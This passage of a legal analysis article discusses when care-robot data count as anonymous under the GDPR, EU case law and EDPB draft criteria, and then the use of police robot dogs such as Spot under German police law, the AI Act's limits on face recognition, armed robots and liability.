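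Bruegger therefore sees calling data anonymous as always a subjective decision to accept the remaining risk. If someone later identifies people in the data, the decision was wrong and the GDPR's duties apply. The company may then have to report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours. Bruegger expects authorities to take it into account if a company used a state-of-the-art method and reacted quickly to a new weakness. A company that only deleted the names could probably expect to be accused of negligence.

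If Bruegger is right, the word "universal" in the title of the 2022 article sounds too ambitious. Kolain and his co-authors could best reply that the GDPR does not demand the certainty that Bruegger finds missing. Recital 26 refers to means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, which excludes many conceivable attacks. The EDPB likewise treats identifiability as a question of likelihood. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which tests whether people can be identified from search data, also assumes that the remaining risk must meet the legal standard but need not be zero.

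This reply is convincing for attacks that the assessor has specified. Anyone who repeats the calculation for the care home table will get one in six. But the assessor has to judge that the neighbour knows only three facts about the woman and that one in six is low enough. Measurement is still useful because it can make these judgements visible, so that an authority or a court can check them. *Issues of Verifying Anonymity* (Stummer-Diel, 2022) more modestly proposes a system of metrics as a possible preliminary solution.

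Bruegger's own work is compatible with structured assessment. The 2024 paper distinguishes 15 ways of arguing that data are anonymous, orders them by logical strength and proposes that companies state for how many years their claim should hold. The 2025 report also proposes a public authority with which companies would register supposedly anonymous data sets. Researchers would try to identify people in them and report any success, and the authority would warn all registered holders of the data. This would help because private assessments depend on the company itself noticing that its method has become outdated.

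### Anonymous for the manufacturer, personal for the home

The Court of Justice's September 2025 decision in *EDPS v SRB* makes it harder to give a data set a single anonymity score. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular in Spain. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone who receives them, because it matters whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone. But the SRB still had to name its recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters, because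 the data were personal for the SRB at that time.

Under the ruling, the coarser table can be personal data for the care home, which has the original records, and anonymous for the manufacturer, but only if the manufacturer has no reasonable way of identifying the residents. If it maintains the robot remotely and can open the original film, it may be able to match the falls in the table to faces. The home must tell residents from the start that the manufacturer will receive data about them, even if the manufacturer cannot identify anyone.

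The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, build on this ruling. If the manufacturer analyses the table on the home's behalf, data that are personal for the home are also personal for the manufacturer. If the manufacturer does independent research, whether the data are personal depends on its own perspective. If it publishes the table, it must also consider what readers could find out. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice case about a press release, where the Court took account of investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person.

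The draft contains three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Roughly, they ask whether someone can isolate one person's record, connect it with other data about that person, or deduce something about the person from the data. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis. The original care home table fails the first criterion because the 97-year-old's record can be isolated. The coarser table does better, but a resident with an unusually high number of falls could still stand out, and if all members of a group have fallen equally often, someone could infer how often any one of them fell. The EDPB considers identification more likely to succeed with individual records that contain many precise attributes, and most of the data a robot collects are of this kind.

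A company can apply the criteria separately to each recipient, taking into account what that recipient knows and can do. It can also ignore these differences, which is easier and more cautious but may lead it to treat data as personal even though they are anonymous for some recipients.

A scoring method from 2022 can still be useful under these rules if the assessor repeats it for each recipient. The same table may receive a low risk score for an outside researcher and a high one for the company that maintains the robot. A manufacturer's contractual promise not to identify residents can lower the risk, but according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, such measures alone do not establish anonymity.

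## Robot dogs in police work

The police of North Rhine-Westphalia own two Spot robots, four-legged machines made by the American company Boston Dynamics. According to Polizei NRW, one was first deployed after a large fire in a residential complex in Essen. Like a care robot, Spot has cameras and can carry microphones, but when the police use it, the state is operating them, and people on the street cannot choose a different police force.

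Kolain studied the use of robot dogs in police work with Carolin Kemper, a colleague at the Speyer institute. According to RAILS, they presented their paper at We Robot in September 2022, under a title that included the question "Strolling Drones, RoboDogs, or Lethal Weapons". The *UCLA Journal of Law & Technology* published it as *K9 Police Robots* (2025). K9 is American shorthand for police dogs. Martini is not an author, but the institute (FÖV in German) ran a wider project on the subject in the research area he heads, from January 2023 to April 2026, according to FÖV's *The police use of robots*.

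### What the robots do and who steers them

Spot is about the size of a German shepherd. KHG's German data sheet *Spot* lists 11 cameras, which the robot uses to find its own way through rooms. It can also climb stairs and open doors. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot to the Rescue*, its arm can lift about 7 kg, and officers can talk to people from a distance through its speaker and microphones.

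According to Kemper and Kolain, either an officer controls such a robot remotely, possibly from far away, or it patrols a route that the police have set beforehand. In both cases the software places the feet and avoids obstacles, so the robot has some autonomy in how it walks but very little in what it is there to do. This may change, as Notebookcheck's *Robot dog searches for drugs and dangerous chemicals* reports that Spot, which Dutch police have used against drug crime since 2021, is to work autonomously in future.

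Around 60 police departments in the United States use the robot dog Spot, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, co-director says*. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that about 2,000 are in operation worldwide, mostly in industry, but that police interest has risen sharply over two years. *Public Security Tech Briefing* (2026), from the German industry association Bitkom, still describes most police robots worldwide as pilots or specialised systems. Manufacturers have broader plans, and Ghost Robotics' *Robotics for Safer Communities* advertises the company's Vision 60 for monitoring crowds and supporting routine patrols. Kemper and Kolain point out that the US Department of Homeland Security has bought this model, which can also carry a weapons system.

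### Danger to officers and public unease

A standoff in Hyannis, Massachusetts, in March 2024 shows why police want robot dogs. A man who had fired at or towards officers had barricaded himself in a house. The state police sent in a Spot robot called Roscoe, which searched two storeys before the man shot it three times, according to Boston Dynamics' *Your Partner in Public Safety*. Boston Dynamics makes Spot and has an interest in telling this story, but the benefit is plain, because an officer or a live dog might otherwise have gone in. The suspect may benefit too, since officers who are out of range have less reason to shoot.

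In New York, by contrast, a public outcry led the police to return their robot dog, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Robotic Police Dogs*. The department had begun using a Spot in late 2020, painted it blue and named it Digidog. Hardly anyone objected until videos appeared, including one of the robot with officers answering a domestic violence report in a public housing block. Critics objected to the cost as well as the robot itself, according to The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025). The department later bought two robot dogs, according to Criminal Legal News.

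According to The Christian Science Monitor's *All bite and no bark?*, Honolulu police used a Spot to check homeless people for fever when they sought temporary shelter. This reduced the officers' risk of infection, but someone who needs a bed for the night can't realistically refuse the scan.

Los Angeles tried to set limits in advance. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the city council voted 8–4 in May 2023 to accept a donated robot worth $278,000, and the police must report on its use every quarter. Criminal Legal News adds that the department's policy rules out face recognition, weapons and routine patrols. Ryan Calo of the Tech Policy Lab similarly supports using robots in situations that the police have specified in writing beforehand. He warns that overuse would make the police seem less human and damage their ties with the community.

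### Drone, dog or weapon

Of the three comparisons in the original title, Kemper and Kolain most clearly reject the one with a police dog. The robots look slightly like dogs, but they collect data wherever they go and can replay orders or open an audio link to someone on the street, which makes them more like older surveillance equipment. If fitted with a gun or pepper spray, they can also use force. Because a robot's role can change with its equipment, a police force cannot settle the legal position for good when it buys the robot.

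*K9 Police Robots* examines the interaction between the person, the machine and the authority, which Kemper and Kolain call "citizen-robot-state interaction". They think that whether the police exercise their authority legitimately depends on how they use the robot in dealing with people. At the 2022 conference, Kolain gave an example that is quoted in The Columbian's *The AIs are here* (2022). A robot tells a man that he may not drink vodka in public, and he answers that it is water. The robot can neither process the answer nor check the bottle, so Kolain saw no sense in using it where social interaction is necessary.

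The first half of this objection is out of date. Software in 2026 can understand the man's answer, and even in 2022 an officer could have listened through the audio link. The second half still holds, because neither the software nor a remote officer can smell what is in the bottle. Under § 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, a machine may issue an official order by itself only if a legal provision allows it and the decision leaves no discretion. An order to leave a square almost always involves discretion, so an officer has to make it. *Police Robot Accountability*, by the American research group the Policing Project, also proposes that only human operators may hold conversations through a robot, and that they must first give their name and agency.

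Kemper and Kolain recommend that the police not simply buy models designed for the military or for industry. Police departments and lawmakers should first examine what the robot is for, whose rights it affects and whether accountability and liability are fully guaranteed. They conclude that robot dogs are currently suitable only for particularly dangerous missions, where they protect officers from harm. That standard would allow the use in Hyannis but not a patrol looking for vodka.

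### Do German police acts cover a walking camera?

The paper examines surveillance mainly under the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement. The following analysis under German police laws is not Kemper and Kolain's. It assumes the police in North Rhine-Westphalia want to use a Spot in a burnt-out house, on patrol around a railway station and in a flat where an armed man is hiding.

The police need a statutory basis only if the robot interferes with someone's basic rights. Essen is an easy case because a robot in an empty ruin hardly does so, but around the station it films passers-by. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an automatic check of number plates interferes with drivers' rights even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once. The court makes an exception for data that a system captures only incidentally and deletes without a trace. Images that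 the robot uses solely to avoid a pram could fall under this exception, but a live video feed to an officer could not.

The patrol therefore needs a statute. § 15a of the state's police act allows video surveillance of individual public places where crimes have repeatedly occurred and where facts suggest that more will follow. It does not require a fixed camera, so a robot that stays on such a square and is clearly recognisable as a police camera could be lawful. Once the robot turns into the next street, it leaves the place for which the police have established these conditions. The rule on body cameras does not apply, because it covers devices worn close to an officer's body. Bavaria has a special provision on drones, but it applies to unmanned aircraft and so does not cover a walking robot like Spot.

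Federal law likewise ties filming to an occasion. § 26 of the Federal Police Act, reproduced as it stood at the end of 2025 in TU Chemnitz's *Synopse Videoüberwachung/Einsatz technischer Mittel im Bundes- und Landespolizeirecht*, allows the federal police to record participants at public gatherings at the border and certain other sites if facts point to considerable danger. The wording does not exclude robots. But a general patrol through a city has no such occasion, and the existing acts probably do not allow it. Each state would have to create its own legal basis, although the states' police acts are very similar, as Humanistische Union's *Problematische Entwicklungen im Polizeirecht* notes.

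The rules are stricter inside the flat. Article 13 of the constitution generally requires a judge's order before the police use technical means to monitor a home, except in urgent cases. The police would be wise to get the order if there is time, because the robot's camera shows and may record everything in the room, although a robot that enters openly is arguably only searching the flat in an officer's place.

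Even with a statutory basis, the use must be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive for its purpose. In the flat, the robot may save a life, and the police have no equally safe alternative. On patrol, an officer could do most of the robot's work better, and the robot's intimidating effect counts against using it. The Constitutional Court observed in its 1983 judgment on the census that people may stay away from a meeting if they expect the authorities to record their attendance. A robot that walks beside a demonstration could easily have this effect, even if its camera captures no more than one on a police van.

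### Live face recognition

A robot with face recognition would identify the people at the station as well as film them. The AI Act bans the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places, with three groups of exceptions. The police may use such identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to avert a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack. The third group covers the search for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

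The exceptions apply only if a member state has passed a law that permits the use, and a court or an independent authority must approve each operation. In urgent cases the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They must also limit the duration and area of each operation and the people they search for. If German law provided for it, a robot dog could thus help to find an abducted child near the station, but it could not compare everyone it passes on its daily round with a list of shoplifters.

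The ban does not cover searching recordings afterwards, which is a considerable gap. The AI Act does not prohibit this practice, but classifies it as high-risk and requires a link to a specific crime or search. A robot that stores its patrol videos would create recordings that could be searched in this way.

German police practice is moving towards more biometric recognition. Police in several states have used live biometric surveillance, in one version from an inconspicuous white van, although lawyers dispute that they had a legal basis. At the beginning of 2026, Saxony was planning a police act that would allow AI-supported video surveillance and biometric matching. Verfassungsblog's *Allwissende Polizei?* (2026) criticises the plan for letting the police intervene before a danger exists and for shifting important decisions from parliament to the administration.

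### Weapons and responsibility for force

In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The police chief said other options would have put officers in grave danger, according to *Robotic Police Dogs Being Adopted Across Country* in Criminal Legal News. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8–3 in November 2022 to allow potentially lethal robots in emergencies, but reversed its decision after protests. A bill to ban armed robots failed in Massachusetts, and California's governor vetoed another because he wanted to keep remote-controlled robots available for less lethal force, according to Governing.

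In Germany the police may use only the weapons that the law permits. In North Rhine-Westphalia, § 58 of the police act lists these weapons, which include batons, pistols and rifles. A second, open-ended list covers aids to physical force, such as handcuffs, irritants and service dogs. An unarmed robot that blocks a doorway could therefore count as an aid, and so could a robot equipped with pepper spray. Federal law classifies irritants as weapons, so the robot with pepper spray could fall into a different category when the federal police use it.

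It seems too simple to argue, as the police could, that a pistol mounted on a robot dog is still just a pistol. The rules on firearms require the police to give a warning where possible, to aim only to stop the attacker where this is enough, and to consider bystanders. These rules depend on the shooter being able to judge the scene, and a delayed camera image is a poor substitute for being there. A legislature that wants armed police robots should authorize them explicitly. Bavaria's police act forbids the police to arm drones.

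Distance also affects when force is necessary. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a shot that is almost certain to kill is lawful only if it is the only way to avert a present danger to life or of serious injury. If the man in the flat can fire only at a robot, nobody's life is in danger. If he is holding a hostage, the danger remains. Under this rule, using a robot should therefore reduce the number of shootings. In Stanford CIS's *The Future of Police Robots Began Last Year*, the ethicist Patrick Lin fears the opposite in practice, because people do more of something when it has fewer downsides for them. The EFF, an American digital rights group, rejects any weapon on a police robot, including tear gas. The Policing Project supports only a moratorium, which fits the limited evidence better and would leave room for the rare case in which a robot could save a hostage.

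If an officer fires a robot's weapon by remote control, the officer and whoever gave the order are responsible under criminal and disciplinary law, as they would be for a shot at close range. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) considers extending the American rules on officers' conduct to robots. This approach works well as long as a person is steering the robot. If software releases pepper spray by itself, there may be a responsibility gap in criminal law too.

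The injured person is better placed to get compensation than the visitor in the nursing home, because in North Rhine-Westphalia the state is liable for unlawful police measures regardless of fault. In the 1980s, the Federal Court of Justice applied the underlying rule to a faulty traffic light that showed green in both directions. A robot that sprays the wrong person because of a software error would be a similar case. However, a court would need the robot's control log to find out whether an officer or the software released the spray. The EU directive on police data requires logs of who consulted or disclosed personal data, but not of who released the spray.
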